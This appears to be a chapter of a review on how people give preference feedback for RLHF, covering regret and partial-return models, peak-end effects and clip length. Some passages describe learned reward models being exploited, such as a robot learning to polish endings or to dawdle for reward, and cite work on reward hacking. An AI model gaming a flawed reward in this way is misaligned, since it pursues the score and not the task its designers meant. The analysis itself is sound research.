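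Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, examined whether people intend a learner to add up its rewards. They showed 39 people 24 different dogs, each taking a single step in a small garden. The dogs had to learn to follow a path to a house and stay out of the flower beds. Thirty-six people gave feedback that a reward-seeking dog could exploit by walking in circles. For instance, they praised the dog for moving along the path but didn't punish it enough for going back, so it could collect more reward by repeating that stretch than by entering the house.

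Most people fell into two groups, though both groups saw the same steps and the same slider. Fifteen people judged the action, rewarding correct steps and punishing wrong ones. Another 16 responded mainly to the kind of square the dog stepped on, and praised it for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house.

In a later experiment, Ho and colleagues had people teach one dog that improved over several days. Praise for the same correct steps declined as the dog mastered them, but continued even after seven perfect days. The decline fits the idea that people reward improvement, though they may also have grown tired of praising. Fatigue can't explain the results of MacGlashan and colleagues, whose groups all judged the same step at the same point in the experiment.

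In both studies, people gave feedback directly to a learner, so the findings may not apply fully to comparisons between two clips. They are most relevant to a designer who collects ratings throughout training. An evaluator who has followed the cup robot for weeks may praise a slow, steady walk at first and mark it down later, when the robot usually does better. If these ratings were pooled to train a reward model, the same walk would have conflicting scores.

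### What the answers can reveal

How people choose between clips affects what an algorithm can learn from their choices, even with unlimited answers. Knox and colleagues call a model of preference identifiable if an algorithm could work out the best behaviour from unlimited answers that follow the model. They proved that the regret model is identifiable. A clip containing only the best actions has a regret of 0 and any other clip has more, so enough comparisons separate those clips from the rest and reveal which actions are best.

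Partial return doesn't always have this property, and Knox and colleagues proved that it can fail in three situations.

**Tasks that can end early.** Adding the same number to every reward can change the best behaviour, but comparisons between equally long clips can't be used to detect the change because they come out the same either way. If the cup robot loses a point per second, it should hurry to the table, whereas if it gains a point per second, it should stay away from the table to keep the task from ending.

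In the delivery game, this meant that with only the original comparisons, the reward functions based on partial return led to worse results than moving at random. Knox and colleagues had to add pairs in which one clip reached the end of the game early.

A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With a factor of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its size. A one-step clip has no later rewards to discount, so its partial return is the same whatever the factor is. This means the discount factor can't be worked out from people's answers about one-step clips, however many answers they give.

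Imagine a tutoring chatbot that can give a student the answer, which earns 2 points and ends the conversation. It can also ask a guiding question, which earns 1 point now and 3 points at the next step. The better choice depends on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Give the answer | Ask a question | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 | Ask a question |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.6 | Give the answer |

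An evaluator who judges by partial return prefers giving the answer in both cases, because 2 is more than 1, so we can't tell from her choices whether she cares about what the student learns later. If she judges by regret, she prefers asking the question in the first case and giving the answer in the second, so her choices contain information about the discount factor.

This matters because the best-known methods for training language models on human preferences treat a whole reply as a single step. The gap is harmless when the conversation ends after one reply, but not when the model is a tutor or an agent whose replies affect what happens next.

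Suppose an agent can take a gamble with an even chance of winning 11 points or losing 10, or play safe and get 0. The gamble is worth 0.5 points on average, so the agent should take it. If the prize is 9 points, the average is −0.5 and the agent should refuse. In both cases, an evaluator who judges by partial return and never errs prefers winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing. These preferences give the order of the outcomes but not how far apart they are, so the agent cannot tell from them whether to gamble.

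With a realistic number of errors, the algorithm could estimate how far apart two clips are, because people make more mistakes when the clips are close. Knox and colleagues consider it undesirable to depend on people's errors following exactly the right pattern.

These proofs assume evaluators who follow a model perfectly, so they don't show that real people are easier to learn from if they judge by regret. But in the experiment with real people's answers, the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when the sets were small, at roughly 20 to 90 preferences. With much larger sets, both models reached near-optimal driving.

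Training can still work when the algorithm assumes the wrong model of people's preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* discusses later work by Knox and others on what happens when people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return. The algorithm then learns to score each action by how far it falls short of the best one, with the best action scoring highest. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring action can still behave well. However, these scores depend on the setting. Turning left to reach a table is only a good action if the table is on the left, so the scores may be less useful if the table moves.

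### When evaluators don't know the best move

Regret-based models rest on the assumption that evaluators can recognise good play. Someone who has never played chess can see that a player lost a queen but not that the sacrifice was a good move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is weaker where evaluators have less expertise. They designed the delivery game so that bad driving was easy to spot but the best route usually wasn't, and regret still predicted choices better than partial return. That result is encouraging for tasks of similar difficulty, but a long piece of computer code is much harder to judge than a three-move clip of a van.

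*SP3O* (2026) proposes a less demanding model, between partial return and regret. It includes future rewards but doesn't require evaluators to know the best possible behaviour. They only need to understand where the behaviour of the agent they are watching is likely to lead, which they may be able to learn from the clips.

The two assumptions can lead to opposite answers. Suppose a clip ends with the cup robot in front of a narrow doorway, where it nearly always spills. The position looks good to an evaluator who imagines the best actions, because an ideal robot would get through without spilling, but bad to someone who has watched this robot before.

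Regret and partial return can also differ when an action's result depends on luck. Regret compares the average result of the chosen action with that of the best one, while partial return counts what actually happened. Buying a lottery ticket for 1 point with a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning 500 loses half a point on average, so the purchase has a regret of 0.5 even if the ticket wins and the partial return is +499. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either measure, depending on their training and the interface. A later section covers how outcomes distort judgments of decisions.

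Showing complete trajectories is one way to avoid choosing between the models. If both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task, their start values are equal and no future rewards remain. Partial return and regret then make identical predictions, as long as actions have predictable results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) compares full trajectories to reduce problems of this kind, but it uses simulated answers, so its results don't show whether people can judge whole trajectories well.

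### Changing how people answer

Instead of looking for the formula that best describes people, a designer can try to make people follow the formula that the algorithm uses. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tested three ways of doing this in the delivery game:

- **Showing the numbers.** The interface displayed each clip's partial return or regret, without telling people to use it. Between 39 and 43 people took part in each group. This isn't practical in real projects, where nobody knows the true rewards, but it shows how easily people can be influenced.
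- **Training.** Ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised using it, with feedback on their answers.
- **Rewording the question.** Nine people per group saw either "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (aimed at partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (aimed at regret).

The researchers also ran two follow-ups with ten people per group. In one, people trained on the delivery game and then judged clips from a game set in space. In the other, the delivery game contained tunnels that sent the van to a random exit. The tunnels let the researchers separate regret from the change in expected return (the partial return plus the end value minus the start value). A van that enters a tunnel unwisely but comes out near its destination scores badly on regret but well on the change in expected return.

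The table shows the share of answers that matched the intended quantity, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Intervention | Intended quantity | Control | Influenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
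| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Rewording | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Rewording, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Rewording, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Showing the numbers had a large effect for both quantities. Training also worked in the original game, but the trained groups were also asked a different question, such as which path had "the highest score so far", so the effect combines training with wording. In the new game, only the training in partial return still worked. People who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to concentrate and felt less able to do the calculation, and the researchers suspect that the extra effort wore them out.

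Asking people about immediate outcomes raised their agreement with partial return by about ten percentage points, which is useful because rewording a question takes no extra effort. Asking about decision-making had no clear effect. One likely reason is that people's answers to the neutral question already largely matched regret, which left less room for improvement. In the tunnel game, neither rewording significantly raised agreement with its intended quantity.

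The experiments on training and wording were small. About 440 answers per group from nine people are less informative than the same number from 440 people, because each person has habits that affect all their answers. The researchers also removed 33 of the 60 participants in the main wording experiment, mostly because they misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention.

Making people follow a formula doesn't guarantee a better reward function. Most interventions improved the behaviour the algorithm learned, but training people in partial return in the original game made it worse. The clips came from random moves, and few pairs included a clip that ended early. Results improved when the researchers added 50 simulated comparisons of such pairs, which suggests that the problem was at least partly the one Knox and colleagues had identified in their proofs.

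People may also resist a formula they disagree with. On a scale from 1 to 7, those trained only on the delivery game rated their agreement with the rule they had learned at 6.3 if it was regret and 4.2 if it was partial return. Evaluators asked to ignore the future may therefore have to give answers they consider wrong.

In the control groups, which nobody tried to influence, regret matched 69 to 73% of answers to the neutral question in the delivery and space games, compared with 54 to 60% for partial return. This supports the earlier finding that people consider what is likely to happen after a clip ends. But both clips in each pair started in the same state, so regret and the position reached always favoured the same clip. Only the tunnel game could distinguish good decisions from good results, and there they matched similar shares of answers (65.9% and 67.8%). It therefore remains unclear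 whether people prefer a clip for its decisions or its results.

A designer can reduce the ambiguity by starting both clips in the same state and saying in the question what to judge. For the cup robot, "Which robot spilled less during the clip?" is about events, "Which robot is now in a better position to finish?" is about the position, and "Which robot made better choices, given where it started?" is about its actions. These wordings are only suggestions, and asking about "better decision-making" had a weak effect, so it makes sense to try them on a few evaluators first. The training formula then has to match the question, because adding up rewards is the wrong way to interpret answers about positions or choices.

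## How people sum up a whole trajectory: peaks, endings and duration

When evaluators compare complete trajectories, the designer may not need to choose between partial return and regret, but the evaluator's job is harder. To compare two forty-second runs of the cup robot, an evaluator has to combine dozens of moments into one judgement, mostly from memory. The usual training formula assumes that she does this by adding up the value of each moment.

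Research on how people look back on pleasant and painful experiences suggests that they often don't. According to the peak-end rule, an overall evaluation follows the most intense moment of an episode and the last one. Duration neglect is the related finding that an episode's length adds little to its remembered evaluation. In its simplest form, the rule is an average of two numbers:

peak-end score = (most intense moment + last moment) / 2

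### Films, cold water and colonoscopies

Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, showed 32 students plotless films, such as a surgical amputation or penguins diving off a glacier. Each film had a short version of about half a minute and a long version about three times that length, and each student saw only one version of each. The students moved a slider while watching to show how good or bad they felt, and they rated their overall pleasure or discomfort as soon as each film ended.

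Students' overall ratings of the six pleasant films had an average correlation of 0.77 with their strongest feeling during the film, 0.70 with their feeling in the last ten seconds and 0.13 with the film's length. For the six unpleasant films, the correlations were 0.76, 0.66 and 0.25. Long unpleasant films got somewhat worse ratings, but students also felt worse as these films went on. When Fredrickson and Kahneman adjusted for the strongest and final feelings, the correlation with length was close to zero for both kinds of film. Two pleasant films, of a puppy and of waves on a beach, got lower ratings in the long version, although students' feelings stayed positive for nearly all of the extra time.

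In a second experiment, 96 students watched the same films and ranked them at the end of the session. The length of an unpleasant film correlated 0.24 with its rank among students who knew about the ranking in advance, and 0.12 among those who had to rank the films from memory without warning.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) tested whether people would choose extra pain. In one trial, 32 men held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the temperature rose to 15°C, which most of them still found unpleasant. Asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

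The milder ending seems to explain the choice. Of the 21 men whose discomfort clearly fell during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the longer trial, compared with five of the 11 who felt little or no improvement. Most participants could tell which trial had lasted longer, but knowing this had almost no effect on what they chose.

Kahneman and colleagues also summarise a study by Donald Redelmeier and Daniel Kahneman in which colonoscopy patients reported their pain every 60 seconds. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes. Pain at the worst and final moments predicted patients' overall evaluations fairly well, immediately afterwards and a month later, but duration had no significant effect.

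In a later randomised trial, which Armitage (2025) describes in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule*, doctors ended some patients' colonoscopies by leaving the tip of the instrument still for a short time before removing it. These patients found the last moments less painful and the whole procedure less unpleasant, and they came back for repeat colonoscopies significantly more often. This trial and the cold-water experiment are stronger evidence than the correlations, in which a patient whose procedure ended badly may also have had a bad time throughout.

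### How the rule compares with a plain average

In *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022) combined 174 results and found that duration had essentially no effect on overall evaluations. The peak-end score correlated with overall evaluations at 0.581 (95% confidence interval 0.487 to 0.661). Peak and end also predicted evaluations better than the first moment, the least intense moment or the trend over time.

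However, the plain average of all the moments predicted evaluations about as well as the peak and the end. The two rules are hard to tell apart because episodes with a high peak and a strong ending usually have a high average too. Both also imply duration neglect, since an average doesn't grow with the number of moments. Liersch and McKenzie (2009), in *Duration neglect by numbers*, use sequences of discomfort ratings to show where the rules differ. Each number stands for five minutes, and higher numbers are worse:

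| Discomfort ratings | Sum | Average | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |
| 2, 5, 8, 6 | 21 | 5.25 | 7 |

Someone who adds up the ratings prefers the shortest episode, while someone who judges by the peak and the end prefers either of the longer ones. Averaging the ratings leads a person to prefer the longer episode if the extra five minutes are rated 4, but not if they are rated 6.

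Whether evaluators average over a trajectory or judge it by its peak and end matters when their judgements are used to train a reward model that adds up rewards across steps. If two trajectories have the same number of steps, the one with the higher average also has the higher sum, so averaging can cause errors only when the trajectories differ in length. Judging by the peak and end can cause errors in both cases.

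Whether the average or the peak-end rule better fits people's overall ratings depends on the episode. Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018), in *Mental effort and discomfort*, gave 401 students between five and nine rounds of mental arithmetic, each a little over a minute long, and asked about their discomfort after every round. Students' later ratings of their total discomfort correlated 0.86 with the average of their round-by-round ratings, 0.84 with the peak, 0.76 with the last round and −0.03 with the number of rounds. The average explained a little of the variation in total ratings that the peak and last round together didn't, and the reverse was also true.

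The average predicts overall ratings better when the material is more varied. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, showed 40 students a virtual reality film of about 14 minutes that begins cheerfully and ends in a murder. Immediately afterwards, the most positive moment explained 42% of the variation in how positively students rated the whole experience, compared with 29% for the average. A week later, the average explained 46% and the peak-end combination 29%. The students rated the individual scenes from memory after rating the whole experience, so their overall impression may have influenced the scene ratings.

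Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) review the limits of the peak-end rule in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*. In earlier studies of ordinary days and of holidays lasting 2 to 16 days, the average was the best predictor of people's overall evaluations. The peak-end rule has the greatest advantage for intense episodes that divide into distinct parts, and it works better when people evaluate the episode soon afterwards. Duration matters more when something draws attention to it, or when people think of the episode as one extended event with a clear beginning and end.

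People may still judge short tasks on a screen mainly by the peak and the end. In *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks*, Xie and Li (2026) had 32 students learn four or eight words in a vocabulary app. The students' overall ratings of pleasantness correlated at 0.76 with the peak-end score but only 0.31 with the average. In a second experiment with 56 students, the researchers added colour and cartoon-like graphics to the completion page, the final check-in page, or both. Either change raised ratings of the whole session, although the number of words to learn stayed the same.

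People who compare two robot runs answer within seconds, which makes them more likely to follow the peak-end rule. But the runs are usually undramatic, which makes people more likely to judge by the average over the whole run. A designer can't know which rule her evaluators follow without testing them, but they will probably give too little weight to a run's length.

### Judging someone else's performance

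In nearly all of these studies, people rated their own feelings. An evaluator who watches the cup robot spill doesn't experience the spill herself, and she usually wants to know how well the robot performed, so different judgments count as mistakes. A preference for the longer cold-water trial is hard to defend because the extra half-minute of pain makes the episode worse. With a robot, the ending often shows whether the task succeeded, so an evaluator may be right to give a lot of weight to whether the cup arrived. It becomes a problem if she gives the same weight to a graceful last step that had no effect on the outcome.

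It's also unclear whether the ending dominates judgments of competence. Hsu and colleagues mention other researchers' proposal that people rely more on the ending when they judge how enjoyable something was, and more on the beginning when they evaluate it for information. If this is right, an evaluator who decides in the first few seconds that a robot is clumsy may not revise her opinion much if the robot later improves.

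Even for feelings, the last moment may shape the overall judgement only if people experience it as an ending. Fredrickson and Kahneman describe an earlier experiment in which pairs of strangers talked for three half-hour sessions. When people thought they had just had their final conversation, their feelings during it closely matched their view of the whole relationship. There was no such match among those who expected to meet again. By analogy, the last frame of an excerpt may influence evaluators less if they know that the robot carried on afterwards.

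Some evidence suggests that observers neglect duration too. In the colonoscopy study, the doctor and nurse who attended each procedure also rated the patient's overall discomfort, without seeing the patient's own ratings. Their judgments followed the worst and final moments and were unrelated to how long the procedure took. Like people evaluating a robot, they were judging something they had watched, but they were judging pain and relying on memory.

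### Lists, graphs and the length of the axis

Liersch and McKenzie studied judgments that didn't rely on memory. They built on an experiment in which Carol Varey and Daniel Kahneman asked people to evaluate other people's unpleasant experiences from lists of discomfort ratings. In that earlier experiment, people could see all the ratings, yet duration explained only about 3% of the variation in their evaluations. They even judged an experience rated 2, 5, 8, 4 to be less unpleasant than one rated 2, 5, 8, although the first included an extra period of discomfort.

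In their own first experiment, Liersch and McKenzie asked 113 students to rate 36 such episodes from 0 to 100. One group saw lists of numbers. Another saw lists with ten slots, enough for 50 minutes, with unused slots left blank. A third group saw bar graphs that also had room for 50 minutes.

Students who saw lists largely neglected duration. Across the two list formats, the average evaluation was 45 for 15-minute episodes and 48 for 35-minute ones, although the longer episodes contained more than twice as much total discomfort. Among students who saw graphs, evaluations rose significantly from 15 to 25 minutes and again from 25 to 35.

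A second experiment, with 120 students, showed why the graphs had helped. Some students saw the same graphs as before. For others, the horizontal axis stopped when the episode did, either in a narrower graph or in one stretched to the usual width. Duration had a much smaller effect in both of these groups. The table shows which rule best explained each student's evaluations:

| What students saw | Adding | Averaging | Peak-end | None of these |
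|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of numbers | 5% | 59% | 19% | 16% |
| List with blank slots | 8% | 29% | 58% | 5% |
| Graph with a 50-minute axis (first experiment) | 37% | 21% | 34% | 8% |
| Graph with a 50-minute axis (second experiment) | 33% | 28% | 38% | 3% |
| Graph that stops with the episode | 13% | 44% | 33% | 10% |
| Graph that stops with the episode, stretched | 18% | 38% | 38% | 5% |

Liersch and McKenzie concluded that students judged how much of the frame the bars filled. The episode 2, 5, 8 fills 15 squares, and the 35-minute episode 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 fills 35. In a frame of 100 squares, they cover 15% and 35%, so the longer one looks worse, as it would to someone adding the numbers. If each frame ends when its episode does, the bars cover 15 of 30 squares and 35 of 70. Both frames are then half full, so the longer episode no longer looks worse.

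In a third experiment, 94 students practised the different calculations under time pressure. With lists, they found averaging easier and more natural than adding, but with graphs, estimating area felt about as easy as averaging. People seem to use whichever method the display makes easy. Blank slots in a list showed the unused time but didn't make the numbers easier to add, which may be why the slots didn't help much.

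The graphs reduced duration neglect more than they reduced reliance on peaks and endings. The peak-end rule still best explained the judgements of about a third of students who saw the 50-minute axis, compared with a fifth of those who saw ordinary lists. These shares are rough because each group had only about 40 students.

In Liersch and McKenzie's study, the group's mean evaluations of ordinary lists correlated 0.84 with the peak-end rule and 0.87 with plain averaging, so the two rules seemed to fit equally well. But three times as many individual students averaged as followed the peak-end rule. When Liersch and McKenzie left out the peak-end minority, the correlation fell to 0.63 for the peak-end rule and rose to 0.95 for averaging. A designer who looks only at pooled answers could therefore conclude that all her evaluators follow peaks and endings when only a few do.

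These students had a major advantage over someone watching a robot, because the page showed a score for every moment. An evaluator watching a video has to judge each moment herself and then remember it. Graphs can help her combine those judgments, but she still has to make them as she watches.

### What a reward model learns from a peak-end judge

Suppose the cup robot makes two runs of five steps each, and every step has a true quality from 0 to 10. In the steady run, the robot walks well and then puts the cup down clumsily. In the uneven run, it sloshes water most of the way but takes one corner very well and finishes neatly.

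| Run | Step qualities | Sum | Peak-end score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6, 6, 6, 6, 2 | 26 | (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 |
| Uneven | 3, 3, 8, 3, 7 | 24 | (8 + 7) / 2 = 7.5 |

If evaluators add, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that they choose the steady run with probability

exp(26) / [exp(26) + exp(24)] ≈ 0.88

A judge who goes by the peak and the end chooses the uneven run. She would still choose it if the worst moment struck her as the most intense, because the steady run would then score 2 and the uneven run 5.

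A reward model that adds has no way to record that she cared about the corner and the finish. It can only change the scores of the steps until the uneven run has the higher total. Suppose it starts from the true qualities, gives equal scores to steps of equal quality, and makes the smallest overall change (measured by the sum of the squared changes) that lets it predict her choice with probability 0.88:

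| True quality of the step | Times in steady run | Times in uneven run | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.43 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 5.43 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 7.14 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 8.14 |

The totals are now about 23.6 for the steady run and 25.6 for the uneven one. Because there are more ordinary steps, they receive the largest changes, though the evaluator hardly considered them. A good ordinary step now scores only 2 points more than a sloppy one, down from 3, so the robot has less reason to carry the cup carefully.

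Other comparisons would correct some of this, since good ordinary steps will sometimes appear in the run she prefers. But if the reward model can detect when the robot is putting the cup down, it will tend to give that moment the extra weight evaluators give to endings. The robot could then learn to improve the ending even if the earlier steps get worse. Xie and Li's findings on decorated pages suggest that a warm closing message might benefit a chatbot in the same way, though their students were rating their own experience, not the app's performance.

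Ignoring duration causes a different error. Suppose one run takes 40 seconds and another takes 80, and evaluators like them equally because they have similar high points and endings. To predict a tie, the reward model has to give both runs the same total reward, so the rewards for the extra 40 seconds must add up to roughly zero, and the robot gains nothing by finishing sooner.

The robot could even learn to take longer. If a calm stretch after a fall improves evaluators' overall impression, as the gentler ending did for colonoscopy patients, the model has to give that stretch a positive total reward. The robot can then collect more reward by walking calmly for longer.

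### Sparing the evaluator's memory

The easiest precaution is to compare trajectories of similar length where the task allows it, because averaging and adding then lead to the same choice. Otherwise, a timeline can help if its axis is the same length for every run. For the cup robot, it could show the tilt of the cup second by second on a 60-second axis, even if the run took only 35 seconds. This requires a measurement for every moment, and if tilt were all that mattered, software could add up the measurements without an evaluator. A timeline is more useful when the evaluator has to weigh a measured quantity against things that only a person can judge.

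Evaluators could also rate the parts before the whole, but there is little evidence that this improves the overall rating. The students in the first film experiment rated their feelings continuously and still neglected duration. When Kahneman and colleagues ran the cold-water experiment, the share of people who chose the longer trial was nearly the same with continuous ratings (69%) as without them (65%). It makes more sense to have software add up the ratings of the parts, so that the evaluator never has to summarise the run. Rating each part takes more of her time, though, and her rating of one part can influence the next.

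Evaluators should also read the question before the video starts. In the second film experiment, the length of unpleasant films correlated about twice as strongly with students' rankings when the students knew the task beforehand. Asking a more specific question may help too. *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues) tested the peak-end rule on people's well-being in everyday life. According to a summary by Back (2025), one of the researchers, peak and end effects depended on whether the question was global or more specific. This is another reason to ask which robot spilled less, and not just which one the evaluator prefers.

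Replay lets evaluators check a moment instead of trying to remember it. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) first watched 12 people compare videos of a robot arm moving cans into bins. The participants overlooked small details, such as a can touching the table, and struggled to decide what mattered before they had seen the range of things the robot might do. Some also found the work tedious.

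The researchers then built a labelling interface with buttons that jump to key moments, such as collisions or the release of the can, and replay them in a loop. If an event occurs in both videos, the evaluator can watch the two moments side by side. Small charts show where a run is unusual compared with the rest, for example in the length of the robot's path. The system starts with pairs that differ clearly, and it regularly repeats an earlier pair to check whether the evaluator gives the same answer.

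Lyu and colleagues tested the interface with 42 people, half of whom used an ordinary one with two videos side by side. Everyone compared 105 pairs and saw ten of them again:

| Measure | Ordinary interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 1,350 s | 1,877 s |
| Mental effort (1 to 7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in answers (1 to 7) | 4.81 | 5.29 |
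| Feeling of overlooking details (1 to 7) | 4.00 | 3.90 |

On average, people gave one more consistent answer out of ten and took 39% longer. The differences in effort, confidence and the feeling of overlooking details were not significant. People who used the ordinary interface were about as confident as the others even though they contradicted themselves more often, so an evaluator's confidence is a poor guide to whether she needs a replay.

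The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from replay, because the FARPLS group also saw the pairs in a different order and, after each repeated pair, got a message that either praised their consistency or suggested a break. The source videos lasted no more than about eight seconds, so they placed much less demand on memory than a forty-second run would.

Lyu and colleagues didn't test whether the interface made people rely less on peaks and endings. Someone who always chooses the run with the neater finish would still score 100% on repeated pairs. To test whether replay corrects this habit, a designer would need pairs like the steady and uneven runs, in which the better run is known to have the worse ending.

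## Choosing between a single frame, a clip and a full trajectory

Long runs are hard to remember, so a designer may prefer to show less. A shorter excerpt also takes less time to judge, and an answer about two seconds of behaviour is easier to connect to a particular action than an answer about forty seconds. But the evaluator may not understand a short excerpt, or it may leave out evidence she needs. How much to show depends on which of these problems is worse for the question being asked.

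### Single frames and short clips

Christiano and colleagues ran an early test of this choice on their simulated robots. They replaced 1.5-second clips with single frames and kept the number of comparisons at 700. The robots performed much worse, and Christiano and colleagues concluded that getting the same results from frames would have taken significantly more comparisons.

A program, not a person, judged the frames in this test. It checked which frame had the higher true reward, which depended partly on velocity. The program had access to the velocity at each instant, but a person can't see it in a still image. With human evaluators, frames would probably have given even worse results on tasks such as running. They might do better where posture matters most, as in one task where the robot only had to keep a pendulum pointing up.

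Christiano and colleagues didn't try single frames on the Atari games because the reward model there needed four consecutive frames. Single frames would also have caused a problem in games where points are rare. The program records a tie when neither excerpt contains a point, which would happen far more often with frames than with clips.

Christiano and colleagues also described, without giving figures, how clip length affected the time real people took to answer. People needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, but for longer clips the time per answer rose roughly in proportion to the length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true, since cutting them further would have saved little time. The system learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame.

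The clips may still have been too short for Qbert, a game about hopping around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. The system trained on people's answers about 1.7-second clips never learned to beat the first level, while systems trained on synthetic answers eventually came close to those trained on the real score. Christiano and colleagues suggested that short clips of the game are confusing. This is plausible, but they reported only one training run with human answers and no test with longer clips.

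Comparing whole trajectories, which earlier researchers had done on simpler tasks, would have been much slower. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about 100 times as many comparisons as those researchers in less than ten times as many hours, so each clip comparison took less than a tenth as long.

### How long a clip should be

Knox and colleagues tested clips of 1 to 20 moves on 30 small versions of their delivery game, again with synthetic answers. Longer clips clearly led to better driving when the simulated evaluators judged by partial return, but helped only slightly or not at all when they judged by regret. One likely reason is that regret accounts for what could happen after the clip ends, so a short clip leaves less out.

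Knox and colleagues compared equal numbers of clips, so the longest clips contained 20 times as much footage as the shortest, and the comparison didn't account for the extra viewing time. A designer with a fixed budget who pays evaluators by the hour can only use longer clips by using fewer of them.

*SP3O* analyses this choice by fixing the total footage. Write L for the number of steps in a clip and N for the total number of steps the evaluator watches. The discount factor is γ, and ν is the largest error she can make when she guesses how well things will go from the end of a clip. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ the error in the estimated value of the agent's behaviour is at most

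√(L × ln(2/δ) / N) / (1 − γ) + γ^(L−1) × ν

The square-root term grows with L because longer clips mean fewer clips, so the estimate depends more on which ones happen to come up. The term with ν shrinks because an evaluator who sees more has less to guess. For example, with γ = 0.9, ν = 5 and δ = 0.05, the limits are:

| Steps per clip | Limit with 1,000 steps of footage | Limit with 10,000 steps of footage |
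|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 35 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 1.9 |

Clips of about 20 steps work best with the small budget, and clips of about 35 steps work best with the large one. *SP3O* reports the same pattern for a simulated running robot, where the best clip length increased with the amount of footage.

A program gave the answers in those experiments too, and the formula leaves out two facts about people. They make more mistakes when they have to sum up a long excerpt from memory, which favours shorter clips, but they also need time to understand each new scene, which favours longer ones. The formula is useful for showing that a small budget calls for shorter clips, but not for choosing an exact length.

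The same work includes a test in which a language model learned to write less toxic passages. A toxicity classifier compared either single sentences or whole passages. As the passages grew from 64 to 256 tokens (word fragments), training on sentences became faster and training on whole passages became slower, although the classifier read about as much text under either method. Toxicity often shows in a single sentence, so this result may not apply to qualities such as the consistency of an argument.

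### Clips that look too similar

Even a clip of the right length is of little use if the evaluator can't distinguish it from the clip it is paired with. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) themselves compared pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots, with 60 pairs for each size of gap in true reward. Their answers matched the true rewards less often as the gap shrank. They knew the tasks well, so ordinary evaluators might find close pairs even harder to judge.

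Designers can make this problem worse by trying to ask informative questions. In a common method, they train several reward models and show evaluators the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. Mu and colleagues showed mathematically, under simplifying assumptions, that this method favours pairs with nearly equal rewards. People are most likely to misjudge these pairs.

Mu and colleagues had the robot practise a variety of distinct behaviours before training, then favoured pairs of clips from behaviours with different expected rewards. When they judged these pairs themselves, their answers were more accurate than with three other methods, although they gave only 20 answers per training run. They also used a simulated evaluator that guessed whenever a pair was close. The share of pairs it could tell apart rose from 33% to 48% on one task but only from 25% to 29% on another.

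Longer clips can help if the difference between two robots is small but steady. Suppose one cup robot earns 0.2 points more than the other every second. By the Bradley-Terry formula, an evaluator would choose the better robot 60% of the time after two seconds and 98% of the time after twenty. This only works if she adds up what she sees. If she judges by the peak and the end, the extra 18 seconds may not help her. They also don't help if the robots differ only in a single stumble that would appear in either clip.

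### Which moment earned the answer

The longer the clip, the harder it is to tell which part the evaluator liked. *PAWS* (2026) gives an idea of how much information is lost. Its algorithm learned from 500 preferences between 64-step clips, then used what it had learned to train an agent. Success fell steadily as the training used shorter pieces, down to 8 steps. In a related test, the agent's ranking of possible actions had a correlation of 0.22 with an expert's when training scored whole segments, but only 0.05 when it scored single steps.

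*Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (Kang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that collecting a separate label for each moment can backfire. In one experiment, robots learned by imitating successful runs labelled for speed, then had to perform the task at the highest speed level. One version used a single label for the whole run, another labelled each moment by the robot's speed within eight steps on either side, and a third used both kinds of label.

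| Labels used in training | Success on the Square task | Success on the Transport task |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 84.3% | 13.3% |
| Each moment | 48.0% | 3.7% |
| Both | 71.0% | 4.0% |

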